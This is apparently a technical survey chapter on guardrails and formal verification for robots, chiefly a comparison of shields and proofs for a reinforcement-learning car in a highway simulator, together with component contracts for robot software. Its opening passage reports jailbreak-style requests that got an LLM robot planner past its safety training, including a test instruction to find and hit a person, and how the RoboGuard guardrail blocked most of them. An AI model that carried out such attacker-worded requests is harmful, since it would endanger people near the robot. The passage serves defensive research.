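*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a guardrail built for a wheeled robot. RoboGuard starts with general rules about not harming people, avoiding hazardous areas and respecting privacy. A second language model, which never sees the user's instructions, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes formulas such as G ¬goto(region 2). An automaton then checks the robot's plan against these formulas. If the plan breaks any of them, RoboGuard replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

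In simulation, the planner accepted 92.3% of harmful requests when attackers had worded them to get past its safety training. RoboGuard reduced this rate to 2.3%. When the same requests were in plain language, RoboGuard reduced the rate from 1.3% to 0.2%. The robot still completed all ten harmless tasks, although ten tasks are too few to rule out a small drop in performance.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, so the remaining failures come from wrong or missing formulas. To write the right ones, the second model sometimes had to recognise, for example, that a hammer can be a weapon. When it wrote the formulas without first reasoning step by step, the failure rate in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. The map also has to be accurate. In one test, someone told the robot to find and hit a person. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first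 because nobody was on the map, and added a rule only after the robot had detected someone. If the robot had failed to detect that person, RoboGuard would have had no rule to enforce.

Laboratory robots have to follow rules about the order of steps and about which substances they may combine. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) translates written rules into monitors that pass, modify or block each action. One monitor, for example, blocks a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. With the best translator, unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of simulated runs, compared with 39.5% with the language model it was built from. Both figures are for robots with monitors, so the difference reflects better translation rather than monitoring itself. Task success rose from 69.7% to 81.2%, partly, it seems, because the better monitors intervened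 wrongly less often. Even the best translator exactly matched the human annotators' condition for only 23.1% of the rules.

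## One highway car verified in several formalisms

Formalisms are hard to compare when each research group works on a different robot. In 2025, ABZ, a conference on rigorous state-based methods, gave several groups the same case study, in which a reinforcement-learning agent drives a simulated car on a highway. The task is to make sure that the car doesn't crash.

### The car, the agents and the requirements

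The simulator, highway-env, contains the agent's car (the ego car) and other cars that all drive in the same direction. In every cycle, normally one second long, the agent observes the positions and speeds of nearby cars and picks an action. It can brake, keep its speed or accelerate, and on a road with more than one lane it can also move left or right. It cannot choose another action until the next cycle, while the other cars can brake or accelerate at any time.

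The main requirement is that the ego car never collides. Some groups added their own goals, such as covering a long distance or keeping right.

The agent's neural network estimates the long-term reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, describes the two agents that come with each road. Training rewarded the base agent for speed and driving in the right lane, and penalised it for collisions. Training rewarded the adversarial agent for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes. The adversarial agent crashed in every run without a shield, which makes it a good test for one.

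### Two cars in differential dynamic logic

Prebet and colleagues prove safety for the ego car and one other car on a single lane. For an ego car that drives behind the other, their hybrid program is

```
other  = a_o := *; ?(−B ≤ a_o ≤ A)
ego    = a_e := *; ?(−B ≤ a_e ≤ A); t_e := t;
         if not safe then (a_e := *; ?(−B ≤ a_e ≤ −b))
limits = if a car has stopped but is braking, or has reached
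         speed V but is accelerating, set its acceleration to 0
motion = {t′ = 1, x_o′ = v_o, x_e′ = v_e, v_o′ = a_o, v_e′ = a_e
          & 0 ≤ v_o ≤ V ∧ 0 ≤ v_e ≤ V ∧ t ≤ t_e + T}
model  = (other; (ego ∪ ?(t < t_e + T)); limits; motion)*
```

Here x, v and a are position, speed and acceleration, with e for the ego car and o for the other. The other car may change its acceleration at any time to any value it is capable of. The ego car's controller last ran at time t_e and must run again within T seconds. The ego car's brakes deliver at least b and at most B. Each car is a point, and the cars collide if the points are less than one car length L apart.

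The test *safe* starts from where the two cars would stop if both braked now:

x_e + v_e²/(2b) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B)

The left side uses the ego car's weakest braking, and the right side uses the other car's strongest. The cars must also currently be at least L apart. Together, these two checks cover the time in between. While both cars brake, the front car loses speed at least as fast as the rear one, so the gap can widen and then narrow but cannot narrow and then widen. It is therefore smallest at the start or the end.

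An action other than braking needs more room, because the ego car may be unable to react for T seconds. If it picks acceleration a, it covers d = v_e·T + ½aT² in that time and reaches speed v_e + aT. Since (v_e + aT)² = v_e² + 2ad, the distance it covers before it stops is v_e²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)·d. The condition becomes

x_e + v_e²/(2b) + (1 + a/b)·d + L < x_o + v_o²/(2B)

If the ego car brakes at b or harder, the extra term disappears. If it brakes more gently but will still stop within T seconds, the condition uses v_e²/(2|a|) as the car's stopping distance.

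The theorem is that if the cars start at least L apart and the first inequality holds, they stay at least L apart after any number of cycles. The proof is by induction, and its invariant is the condition above with T replaced by the time left before the controller has to run again. The other car's behavior can't violate the invariant, because the condition already assumes the hardest possible braking.

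If the ego car is in front, the danger is a collision from behind, and the ego car's fallback is to accelerate. Neither car can exceed V, so the ego car loses no more ground once it reaches V. To an observer moving at V, each car appears to brake to a standstill, so the same reasoning works with V − v in place of v. Suppose V = 40 m/s, both cars accelerate at 5 m/s², and the ego car drives at 25 m/s with the other car behind it at 35 m/s. By the time both reach 40 m/s, the ego car has fallen 15²/10 = 22.5 m behind the observer and the other car 5²/10 = 2.5 m. The gap shrinks by 20 m, so the cars' positions must be more than 25 m apart at the start.

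Prebet and colleagues prove the two cases separately. A car with one vehicle close in front and another close behind might need to brake and accelerate at once, and the two-car model doesn't cover this.

KeYmaera X checks all the proofs in about three minutes, not counting the time people spent finding the invariants and writing the proof scripts.

### Thirty metres to keep speed, sixty to accelerate

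Suppose both cars drive at 25 m/s and brake at 5 m/s² (so b = B = 5), T = 1 s, and each car is 5 m long. Each car needs 25²/10 = 62.5 m to stop. These distances cancel, leaving only the extra term and the car length.

| Action | Extra term (1 + a/b)·d | Distance needed between positions |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 0 | more than 5 m |
| Keep speed | 1 × 25 = 25 m | more than 30 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 2 × 27.5 = 55 m | more than 60 m |

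If the ego car accelerates for one second instead of keeping its speed, it travels 2.5 m further in that second. It then drives at 30 m/s and needs 90 m to stop instead of 62.5 m, which adds 27.5 m, for a total of 30 m.

The condition leaves out the speed limit, which makes it stricter than necessary at high speed. If both cars drive at 38 m/s and the limit is 40 m/s, the formula allows for the ego car reaching 43 m/s within the second and so requires a gap of 86 m. A car that stops accelerating at 40 m/s needs just over 60 m.

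### The condition on the network

The network scores braking, keeping speed and accelerating. The car takes the action with the highest score, or the slower action if there is a tie. Prebet and colleagues add this step to the model and prove that the new model refines the old one, so the safety theorem also holds for the new model.

ModelPlex and VerSAILLE then reduce the theorem to a condition on the network alone. In every state where the first inequality holds and the cars are at least L apart, one of these must be true:

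- The score for braking is highest.
- The score for keeping speed is highest, and the distance is large enough to keep speed.
- The score for accelerating is highest, and the distance is large enough to accelerate.

For two cars at 25 m/s and 40 m apart, the network may therefore score braking or keeping speed highest, but not accelerating.

The network also receives data on up to three further cars. The dL model doesn't include them, so the verification assumes that each of them is faster than the car behind it.

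### Results for two networks

Prebet and colleagues trained two networks and checked both with NCubeV, which returned an example input for every unsafe region. They started simulations from these examples, once with the simulator's default traffic and once with a front car that makes an emergency stop.

| | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 of 256 nodes | 2 of 16 nodes |
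| Cars on the road | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with unsafe actions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes in default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes with a braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Every simulation began in a state where the network was already known to choose wrongly, so the crash counts do not measure crash rates in ordinary driving. If the team ran one simulation per region, the large network crashed in about 4% of its simulations in default traffic and 24% when the front car braked, while the small network crashed in 44% and 79%.

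The large network never crashed in 1,000 runs of default traffic, all started from states inside the invariant. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the front car braked and the follower had only its weakest brakes. A monitor that replaced unsafe actions and a shield that took the best permitted action each reduced the crashes to zero. In default traffic, the average reward was 17.63 with the shield, the same as for the unprotected network, and 16.72 with the monitor. The shield was able to keep speed and did so in 6.3% of time steps, while the monitor never did.

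The team trained the small network to avoid these failures. At least 80% of its training runs started inside the invariant, and each surrounding car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in every cycle. The team made the network smaller to speed up verification, and assumed that the brakes always deliver exactly 5 m/s² to make the task easier.

The small network didn't crash in 1,000 runs with a braking front car, but NCubeV found 11,059 unsafe regions. The 1,000 runs show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of such runs end in a crash, and they cover only the kinds of starting state that the simulator generates. The table doesn't show that the small network drives worse than the large one, because the small network's check covered more cars and used different brakes.

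### When "brake" speeds the car up

Prebet and colleagues first found that they couldn't use the agents that came with the case study. In the written specification, the accelerate action raises the car's speed. In the simulator's configuration for those agents, however, an action only raises or lowers a target speed in steps of 5 m/s, and a simple controller adjusts the real speed towards the target. If the car drives at 10 m/s and its target is 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. Prebet and colleagues note in their conference slides that "accelerate" can similarly slow the car down.

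The dL proof assumes that braking reduces speed by at least b every second until the car stops, so it does not apply to those agents. The team switched the simulator to a setting where actions directly determine the acceleration, and trained new networks.

They call such differences the model-to-simulation gap, and they found several more:

- The specification allows the front car to brake as hard as it can. The simulator drives the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study congestion, and these cars hardly ever brake hard. The large network therefore had little chance to learn about emergency stops.
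- The specification allows the ego car's brakes to deliver as little as b, but the simulator always gives it the full B.
- The simulator seems to start runs from only a small part of the allowed states. NCubeV's examples led to crashes in default traffic that 1,000 random runs had missed.
- Cars in the simulator occasionally drive backwards or exceed the speed limit, which would have switched the shield off until the team relaxed its test.

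The last difference is that the simulator moves cars in short time steps instead of continuously. When the team replaced the small network's choice with emergency braking, 181 of the crashes in default traffic and 40 of those with a braking front car still happened, which contradicted the theorem that braking keeps the car safe. The time steps caused these crashes. If a program moves a braking car at its old speed throughout each step, a car that brakes from 25 m/s travels 1.25 m too far with 10 steps a second, and 0.125 m too far with 100. A slower car in front also travels too far, but by less, so the simulated gap comes out too small. With shorter steps these crashes disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

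When the model and the simulator disagree, either may be wrong. Prebet and colleagues kept their model and changed the simulator because the written specification supported the model. They point out that many projects have no such specification, and then it is unclear whether to retrain the network or rebuild the proof.

### Enforcing a safe distance with Asmeta

Bombarda and colleagues left the supplied agents unchanged and put an enforcer between the agent and the car. They used the Asmeta toolset to write the enforcer as an abstract state machine, a set of "if condition, then update" rules. It runs alongside the simulator and can replace the agent's action in every cycle.

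It contains no equations of motion. Its knowledge of physics is a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of rules for safe driving. If v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and A, b and B are as before, the safe distance is

v_r·ρ + ½Aρ² + (v_r + Aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The main rule orders the car to slow down when the distance between bumpers is no greater than this. Other rules tell the car to accelerate when it has plenty of room (for instance, 1.7 times the safe distance) and to move right when the lane on the right is free.

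With both cars at 25 m/s and the values used above, the safe distance is 27.5 + 90 − 62.5 = 55 m between bumpers, or 60 m between positions. The dL condition requires the same distance for accelerating. The enforcer brakes at any shorter distance, whereas the dL condition lets the car maintain its speed until the distance falls to 30 m.

The team used the model checker nuXmv to verify the rules. They couldn't prove the requirements in linear temporal logic, so they restated them as invariants, such as "if the distance is at most the safe distance, the next action is to slow down". These are reactive properties, so verifying them shows that the enforcer issues the right command. Whether that command prevents a collision depends on the RSS formula and on how the simulator carries out "slow down". The team used the supplied agents, so the enforcer's command probably also changed a target speed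 instead of applying the brakes.

Whatever the command did exactly, it worked well in simulation. Each run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds, and there were 50 runs for every combination of settings. With one decision per second, the results were:

| Road and agent | Crashes without enforcer | Crashes with enforcer | Average distance without enforcer | Average distance with enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
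| One lane, base | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.97 km | 1.44 km |
| One lane, adversarial | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.08 km | 1.47 km |
| Three lanes, base | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1.97 km | 2.01 km |
| Three lanes, adversarial | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0.35 km | 1.97 km |

Across all settings, including runs with two decisions per second, the agents crashed 210 times in 400 runs without an enforcer and once in 800 runs with an enforcer. But 200 of the 210 crashes involved the agent whose training had rewarded crashing. The base agent crashed in 10 of its 200 runs without an enforcer, all on a three-lane highway.

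The single crash with an enforcer happened because the agent observes only the four closest cars ahead. These were all in other lanes, so the car in the agent's own lane entered its observations only while the agent was overtaking one of the four. With one decision per second, the enforcer then acted too late to prevent the crash. No crash occurred in 100 runs with two decisions per second.

The rule for keeping right made the adversarial agent drive farther in the right lane (0.83 km instead of 0.09 km), but the base agent drove less far there (1.34 km instead of 1.79 km). The enforcer treats the lane on the right as free only if it would observe no car ahead there. Otherwise, it can overrule the agent's moves to the right. It also doesn't check for cars coming up from behind in that lane.

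A stricter version of the main rule assumes that the ego car drives at top speed and the front car stands still. At 40 m/s, this gives a safe distance of 245 m, which is more than the 200 m the agent can observe, so the car would brake whenever it observes another car. On one lane, the base agent covered 80 m with this rule.

The enforcer added at most 6.07 seconds of computing time per run on average. Such a run has 200 decisions, so the enforcer added about 0.03 seconds to each, short compared with the half-second cycle.

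### Online model checking

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) calculate where the cars will be instead of relying on a distance formula. The agent ranks its actions from best to worst, and a model checker tests them in that order. The formal model contains the current positions and speeds of all observed cars and rules for how they move. The checker only has to search as far as the next cycle, which avoids state explosion and keeps each search short. The car takes the first action for which the checker finds no violation.

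The car's time to collision with any other car must never drop below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Japanese and United Nations rules use the same threshold for emergency action.

Checking one cycle ahead is not enough to rule out a collision. Suppose two cars drive at 25 m/s with 15 m between their bumpers. The gap isn't closing, so there is no time to collision. If the front car then brakes at 5 m/s² for a second while the ego car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 12.5 m and closes at 5 m/s. The time to collision is 2.5 seconds, which still meets the requirement. But the ego car now needs 62.5 m to stop and the front car only 40 m. If the front car keeps braking, the ego car will hit it even if the shield applies full braking. The dL condition would have forbidden keeping speed at this distance because it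 covers the cars' motion until both have stopped.

Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues tested the shield on one lane and on three. They report that it effectively prevented collisions with little loss of efficiency, but their summary includes no crash rates or computing times.

### Fixed distances in ProB

*Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) describes an earlier shield for the same simulator. Vu also co-wrote the ABZ case study. The shield is a model in B, a method that represents a system as variables and operations. Each operation has a guard, which is the condition under which it is allowed. The tool ProB evaluates the guards in every cycle and passes the permitted actions to the agent.

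The guards use fixed distances on a three-lane road:

- Accelerating requires at least 40 m to the car in front, and keeping speed at least 30 m.
- A lane change requires that no car in the new lanes is within 10 m, that no slower car is up to 30 m ahead, and that no faster car is up to 20 m behind.
- Braking is always allowed, unless the car in front is less than 10 m away and a lane change is possible.

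The model stores every car's position, speed and acceleration, but it has no equations for them. After an action, most of the variables may take any value, and the rest are constrained by checks on the action's effect. After "accelerate", for example, the ego car's speed must not have fallen by more than 0.05 m/s unless the car has crashed.

Vu trained two agents and ran each 1,000 times, for up to a minute per run. The shield reduced the crash rate from 54.6% to 8.2% for the agent trained with the simulator's standard rewards, and from 21.5% to 2.6% for the agent trained with a doubled penalty for collisions. With standard rewards, the shielded car drove more slowly, at 21.5 instead of 23.4 m/s, but got further on average because it crashed less often.

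Vu also tested other requirements, including limits on speed and acceleration and a minimum spacing of 10 m along the road and 2 m to the side. The agent with standard rewards kept this spacing throughout 6.4% of runs without the shield and 49.2% of runs with it. These results come from simulation, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues proved their Simplex design safe in Event-B, a related method.

### Disturbances in Stark

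All the conditions so far assume that the observed positions are correct. If the ego car is 29 m behind another car but measures 31 m, it will keep driving at 25 m/s although it needs a gap of more than 30 m. *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025) studies how well a driving agent copes with perturbations, using Stark, a tool for physical systems that operate under uncertainty. A Stark program controls one car, and the other cars are part of its unpredictable environment.

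They state robustness requirements in a temporal logic called RobTL and check them by statistical model checking, which uses many simulated runs to estimate how likely a requirement is to hold. They also discuss using a second logic, DisTL, to validate reinforcement-learning agents. Such estimates can cover disturbances that would make a dL proof much harder, but they can miss rare failures, as Prebet and colleagues' 1,000 crash-free runs did.

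### The same moment under four checks

The four distance rules can be applied to the same two situations, with the values from the worked example and one decision per second. The ego car drives at 25 m/s in both situations. Time to collision is calculated for a front car that holds its speed.

| Check | Front car at 25 m/s, positions 40 m apart | Front car at 10 m/s, positions 60 m apart |
|---|---|---|
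| dL condition | Brake or keep speed | Brake |
| Asmeta enforcer | Brake | Brake |
| ProB guards | Brake or keep speed | Brake, keep speed or accelerate |
| Two seconds to collision | Brake, keep speed or accelerate | Brake or keep speed |

The ProB guards agree with the dL condition when both cars drive at the same speed, but they don't depend on speed. If the ego car accelerates towards the slow car, a second later it is driving at 30 m/s, with 37.5 m between the bumpers. The gap would shrink by 40 m while the ego car brakes to 10 m/s, so it can avoid a crash only by changing lane, even if the front car never brakes. This may explain some of the crashes that remained with Vu's shield.

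Only the dL work examined the network itself, so only it could show in advance where an unshielded network would choose wrongly. It also exposed the confusion over "brake", because the proof needed a definite acceleration for every action. The checks in the B model could have caught the same fault during a run by detecting a step in which the car was told to accelerate but lost speed. The Asmeta rules contain no such check.

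However, the dL model has one lane and assumes that the ego car always knows where the other car is, so it could not have revealed the crash that Bombarda and colleagues found by running their enforcer on three lanes. That crash happened because the agent observes only four cars. None of these studies proves that a car with a trained network, several lanes and limited observations never collides.

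## Combining both kinds of proof in one safety claim

Bombarda and colleagues proved that their highway enforcer gives the right command, but not that the command prevents a crash. To prove that too, an engineer has to connect a proof about events with a proof about motion. The usual link is a contract, which states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. One component's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption. An assumption that no component satisfies is a claim about the outside world, and someone has to check it there.

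### Contracts for the braking robot

The corridor robot needs up to 0.9 m to stop from 2 m/s. Suppose its parts have these contracts:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Obstacles are stationary and the light is good | *obstacle* occurs while the obstacle is still at least 1 m away |
| Software | *halted* arrives within 0.6 s of *stop* | *stop* follows *obstacle* within 0.2 s, and the requested speed never exceeds 2 m/s |
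| Platform | The floor is level and dry | The robot never exceeds the requested speed. After *stop* it slows at 4 m/s² or more, and it reports *halted* when it stands still |

The motion proof uses four premises from this table: the speed limit, the 1 m, the 0.2 s delay and the 4 m/s². It shows that the robot stops at least 0.1 m short of the obstacle. The motion proof can't establish the delay, which is only a number in its equations, so the 0.2 s comes from a timed check of the software, for example in tock-CSP.

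The software check in turn depends on a premise from the motion proof. After *stop*, this software waits for *halted* before it accepts any other event, so it would deadlock if *halted* never came. Braking from 2 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 0.5 s, so *halted* arrives in time.

Now suppose that a network sets the brake, and that a conformance proof shows its output is never more than 0.085 below full braking on a scale from 0 to 1. (The braking network is imaginary, and the 0.085 figure comes from the Segway's tilt correction.) If deceleration is proportional to the output, the robot slows at no less than 0.915 × 4 = 3.66 m/s². It then needs at most 0.4 + 4/(2 × 3.66) = 0.95 m to stop, still less than 1 m. It stands still within about 0.55 s of *stop*, so the software's assumption also holds.

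The motion proof also gives the largest acceptable tolerance ε, which the Segway proof could not give. The robot has 0.6 m left when the brakes act, so 0.5/(1 − ε) must be less than 0.6, and ε must be less than about 0.167. A network with a tolerance of 0.2 might pass its own conformance proof, but the robot could need 1.025 m in total to stop.

### Missing delays and circular assumptions

The word "after" in the platform's contract is ambiguous. The software's guarantee covers when it sends the brake command, but the motion proof depends on when the robot starts to slow down. If the brakes take 0.1 s to build up pressure, the robot travels another 0.2 m and needs 1.15 m to stop. It then hits the obstacle even though every component has met its contract as written.

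With the network in control of the brake, the robot has about 5 cm to spare, which it covers in 0.027 s. All the delays that the contracts leave out, including sensor processing and any wait in a message buffer, have to fit into that time. The remedy is to quantify each delay and use the sum in the motion proof.

Circular assumptions cause a different failure, because "A if B" and "B if A" together imply neither A nor B. Suppose the software sends *stop* once the platform reports that its brakes are ready, and the platform prepares its brakes once it receives *stop*. Both contracts hold if neither event ever happens, but the robot then drives into the obstacle.

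Every closed loop is circular in some way, since the software reacts to the motion and the motion depends on the software. This circularity is harmless if each component's guarantee depends only on what the others did earlier. Until the first moment at which any component broke its guarantee, all the others would have kept theirs, so that component's assumptions would have held and its guarantee would have held too. The dL proofs use the same idea to go from one control cycle to the next. The argument works for safety properties but not for liveness properties, which have no first moment of violation.

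### Separate models linked by logic

The Robot Operating System (ROS) divides control software into nodes, which are programs that exchange messages. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, write a contract for each node in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". If a node's input i satisfies its assumption A, the node eventually produces an output o that satisfies its guarantee G:

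A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o)

Here ⇒ means "implies" and ◇ means "eventually", like F in LTL. When one node feeds another, a rule joins their contracts:

from A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁, A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂ and G₁ ⇒ A₂, conclude A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂

Other rules cover a node that feeds several others, a node that collects several inputs, and loops. These rules all require that no contracts depend on each other in a circle.

For the braking robot, these rules could show that an obstacle event eventually leads to braking, but not that 1 m is enough, because ◇ sets no deadline. Luckcuck and colleagues chose ◇ because they had no precise timing constraints, and suggest refining it later in development. The rule for several inputs also assumes that each output stays available until the others arrive. This is risky for a distance reading, which is wrong by 0.2 m after 0.1 s when the robot is moving at 2 m/s.

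Their case study is a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 points in a nuclear waste store. They reduced its software to four nodes and checked each one in a different way:

| Node | Guarantee | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Gives a single estimate of the rover's position | Code review |
| Navigation | Reports arrival when the estimated position matches the commanded one | 47 simulated runs |
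| Agent | Chooses whether to inspect, move on or return to the exit | Model checking of the program |
| Radiation sensor | Labels readings below 120 green, from 120 to below 250 orange, and the rest red | Proof by hand |

Luckcuck and colleagues compose the nodes' guarantees to derive that if the rover has a unique position and a valid radiation reading, the agent's guarantee eventually holds. To do this, they had to show that the other nodes' guarantees imply the agent's assumption. The agent assumes only that the radiation label is red, orange or green, which is true by definition. The composition therefore confirms that the nodes are compatible, but most of the assurance comes from the checks on individual nodes.

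Some of those checks are weaker than they look. In the navigation runs, the rover stopped 21.4 cm from its goal on average. Luckcuck and colleagues had set a tolerance of 25 cm and concluded that the node meets its contract, but the worst run ended 43 cm away. Even if the tolerance applies to each coordinate separately, the rover could stop at most about 35 cm from the goal. (The reported standard deviation of 4 mm can't be right, since the best and worst runs alone imply at least 3.7 cm.) Part of the excess may come from localisation, because the contract concerns the estimated position and the experiment measured the true one. Whatever the cause, a motion proof that assumed the rover always stops within 25 cm of its goal would have a false premise.

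The agent's contract also contains a mistake. It is supposed to send the rover to the exit if the radiation is dangerous or if no waypoint remains. But the formula for the second condition only requires that some number i has no waypoint after it, and i need not be the rover's current waypoint. The last waypoint never has a successor, so this condition is always true and the contract, read literally, always sends the rover to the exit.

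The model checker didn't expose this mistake because people translated the contract into its input language by hand and wrote what they had meant. Hand translation can also introduce errors. One version of the inspection property would have accepted an agent that skipped waypoint 4 and inspected waypoint 5, because the *inspect* action doesn't name a waypoint. The team noticed this and also checked the agent's record of inspected waypoints.

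A tool called VANDA checks the syntax of the contracts and generates a runtime monitor for each node. The monitors added negligible time to the rover's mission. They check guarantees but not assumptions, so they can't identify the cause when the environment makes a node fail. All other steps in the composition are manual, including writing the contracts and applying the rules.

Luckcuck and colleagues expect engineers to test machine-learning nodes, such as a vision classifier, rather than prove them correct. The contract still helps because it specifies exactly what the tester should look for.

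### Differential equations in the robot's diagram

Another approach describes the software and the physics in one mathematical language, so no translation between them is needed. *Diagrammatic physical robot models* (Miyazawa, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) does this for RoboSim, a simulation notation related to RoboChart. A block diagram shows the robot's rigid parts, joints, sensors and actuators, and differential equations describe how the joints, sensors and actuators behave. Another diagram, the platform mapping, defines how this hardware provides each event and operation the software uses.

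For the braking robot, the mapping could state that *obstacle* occurs when the range sensor's output falls to 1 m, and that *stop* sets the brake's input. The equations for the brake would then have to describe how its pressure builds up, so the delay would be modelled explicitly instead of being left unspecified by the word "after".

RoboTool translates the diagrams into CyPhyCircus, a hybrid process algebra. This is a version of CSP in which variables can follow differential equations between events. In simplified notation, with x as the distance to the obstacle, the braking robot is

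```
CRUISE = {x′ = −v, v′ = 0} until x = 1;  obstacle → REACT
REACT  = {x′ = −v, v′ = 0} for at most 0.2 s;  stop → BRAKE
BRAKE  = {x′ = −v, −4 ≤ v′ ≤ −3.66} until v = 0;  halted → END
```

This model produces both the event trace ⟨obstacle, stop, halted⟩ and the trajectory, so an engineer can check both the order of events and x > 0 without a contract linking the two.

Miyazawa and colleagues use one language but two verification tools. FDR checks the software in discrete time, and Flow*, a reachability tool, handles the hybrid model of the platform. Their running example is a marXbot, a small modular robot that detects obstacles and moves away from them. They also modelled a dressing robot, a firefighting drone and a vacuum cleaner for solar panels. RoboTool checks that the diagrams are well formed and generates the mathematical model and input files for simulators, but people still have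 to supply the equations and the properties.

The physical models cover only rigid bodies. In RoboSim's software models, the software reads its inputs and produces its outputs in zero time, and then time advances to the next cycle. A network that takes 0.05 s to compute its output would let the braking robot travel another 10 cm, twice its remaining margin, so the engineer would have to represent that time elsewhere in the model.

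### An aircraft proof in Isabelle

The York group had already used Isabelle for the Segway's reactive contracts. *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (Huerta y Munive, Foster and colleagues, 2024) extends Isabelle to differential equations with a framework called IsaVODEs. The framework's hybrid programs resemble those of dL, but they can also use Isabelle's libraries for matrices, trigonometry and software data structures.

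The introductory example is an aircraft that must avoid an intruder at the same altitude. Our aircraft flies at speed v_o and turns at rate ω. The intruder flies at speed v_i, and relative to our aircraft it has position (x, y) and heading θ:

x′ = v_i·cos θ − v_o + ω·y

y′ = v_i·sin θ − ω·x

θ′ = −ω

A collision means x = y = 0. The controller may fly straight (ω = 0) if

v_i·sin θ·x − (v_i·cos θ − v_o)·y > v_o + v_i

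or turn (ω = 1) if a similar condition holds. The proof has three steps:

1. After the controller has run, either ω = 0 and the condition for flying straight holds, or ω = 1 and the condition for turning holds.
2. Each condition stays true while the aircraft moves.
3. Neither condition can be true at x = y = 0, so no collision occurs.

For straight flight, the second step is short enough to do by hand. With ω = 0, the left side of the condition is y′·x − x′·y. Since x′ and y′ are constant, the rate of change of this expression is y′·x′ − x′·y′ = 0, so its value never changes. At a collision the value would be 0, which is not greater than v_o + v_i.

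The condition implies a stronger result than the theorem. On a straight relative path, the intruder's closest distance is the left side of the condition divided by the relative speed, and that speed is at most v_o + v_i. The aircraft therefore stay more than one unit of distance apart.

A person must find the two conditions. Isabelle then proves that they are invariants by differentiating them, without solving the differential equations. Sledgehammer, which calls external automatic provers, handles the remaining arithmetic. Huerta y Munive and colleagues also connect Isabelle to Mathematica and SageMath, which can propose solutions to differential equations.

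The theorem covers fewer situations than its wording suggests. Suppose both speeds are 1 and the intruder flies in the opposite direction. The straight-flight condition then becomes y > 1 and the turning condition y > 3. If the intruder is about to pass at y = −2, straight flight is safe, but both tests fail. As in dL, the theorem is then trivially true and gives the pilot no safe option. The engineer should therefore also prove that the controller always has a permitted action.

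For larger systems, IsaVODEs can work out which variables a program changes. While the robot brakes, its position and speed change but the software's mode does not, so anything already proved about the mode remains true. An engineer can then prove facts about the software and the motion separately in the same prover.

### Choreographies for a cart and two arms

Majumdar, Yoshida and Zufferey (2020), in *Multiparty Motion Coordination*, combine events and motion for several robots that work together. The programmer writes a choreography, which describes the whole group's messages and movements in order. In their example, a cart moves between a red and a green robot arm. If it chooses the green arm, the choreography is roughly:

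1. The cart tells both arms which one it has chosen.
2. The cart drives to the green arm while that arm continues its own work.
3. The cart sends *ready*, then stands still while the arm picks up an object.
4. The arm sends *ok*, and the cart drives back.

The choreography uses a "separating conjunction" to specify that the red arm works independently of the other two robots, sharing no messages, physical dynamics or space with them until the round ends. Without it, the red arm would have to synchronise with every step of the others, because time passes for all three robots at once.

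Each movement has a contract that specifies what it assumes about the other robots' movements and which space it occupies over time. Before the program runs, a type checker checks that robots can carry out simultaneous movements without colliding, that messages and movements fit together in time, and that each robot's program follows its part of the choreography. A program that passes cannot deadlock, and its robots cannot collide as long as the contracts hold.

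The checker also distinguishes movements that a message may interrupt from those it may not. The corridor robot ignored obstacles while it turned. If its sensor were a separate participant that could send *obstacle* during an uninterruptible turn, the checker would reject the program because the robot could not receive the message.

SMT solvers do much of the verification, though Majumdar and colleagues describe the process as semi-automatic. On their more complex examples, verification timed out without the separating conjunction. They compiled checked programs for real arms and carts. The main restriction is that only one robot at a time may carry out an uninterruptible movement, and that robot must send the next message. This rules out two arms lifting a heavy object together. Majumdar and colleagues also make simplifying assumptions about sensing and feedback control.

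| Approach | Link between events and motion | Case study | What software automates | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luckcuck and colleagues | Logical contracts between nodes | Nuclear inspection rover | Syntax checks and runtime monitors | Contracts, their composition and a check for each node |
| Miyazawa and colleagues | Platform mapping in one hybrid process algebra | Obstacle-avoiding marXbot | Simulation files and mathematical models | Differential equations and properties |
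| Huerta y Munive and colleagues | One hybrid program | Aircraft collision avoidance | Invariant proofs and most arithmetic | Invariants |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Messages and movements in one choreography | Cart and two arms | Type checking and code generation | The choreography and the movement contracts |

Separate models are easier to maintain, since an engineer who replaces one node has to recheck only that node if its contract stays the same. They also let engineers check each node with a different method, including testing. However, they depend on informal translations, which can easily go wrong, as the rover example shows. A shared language removes many of these translations but requires equations for everything that moves.

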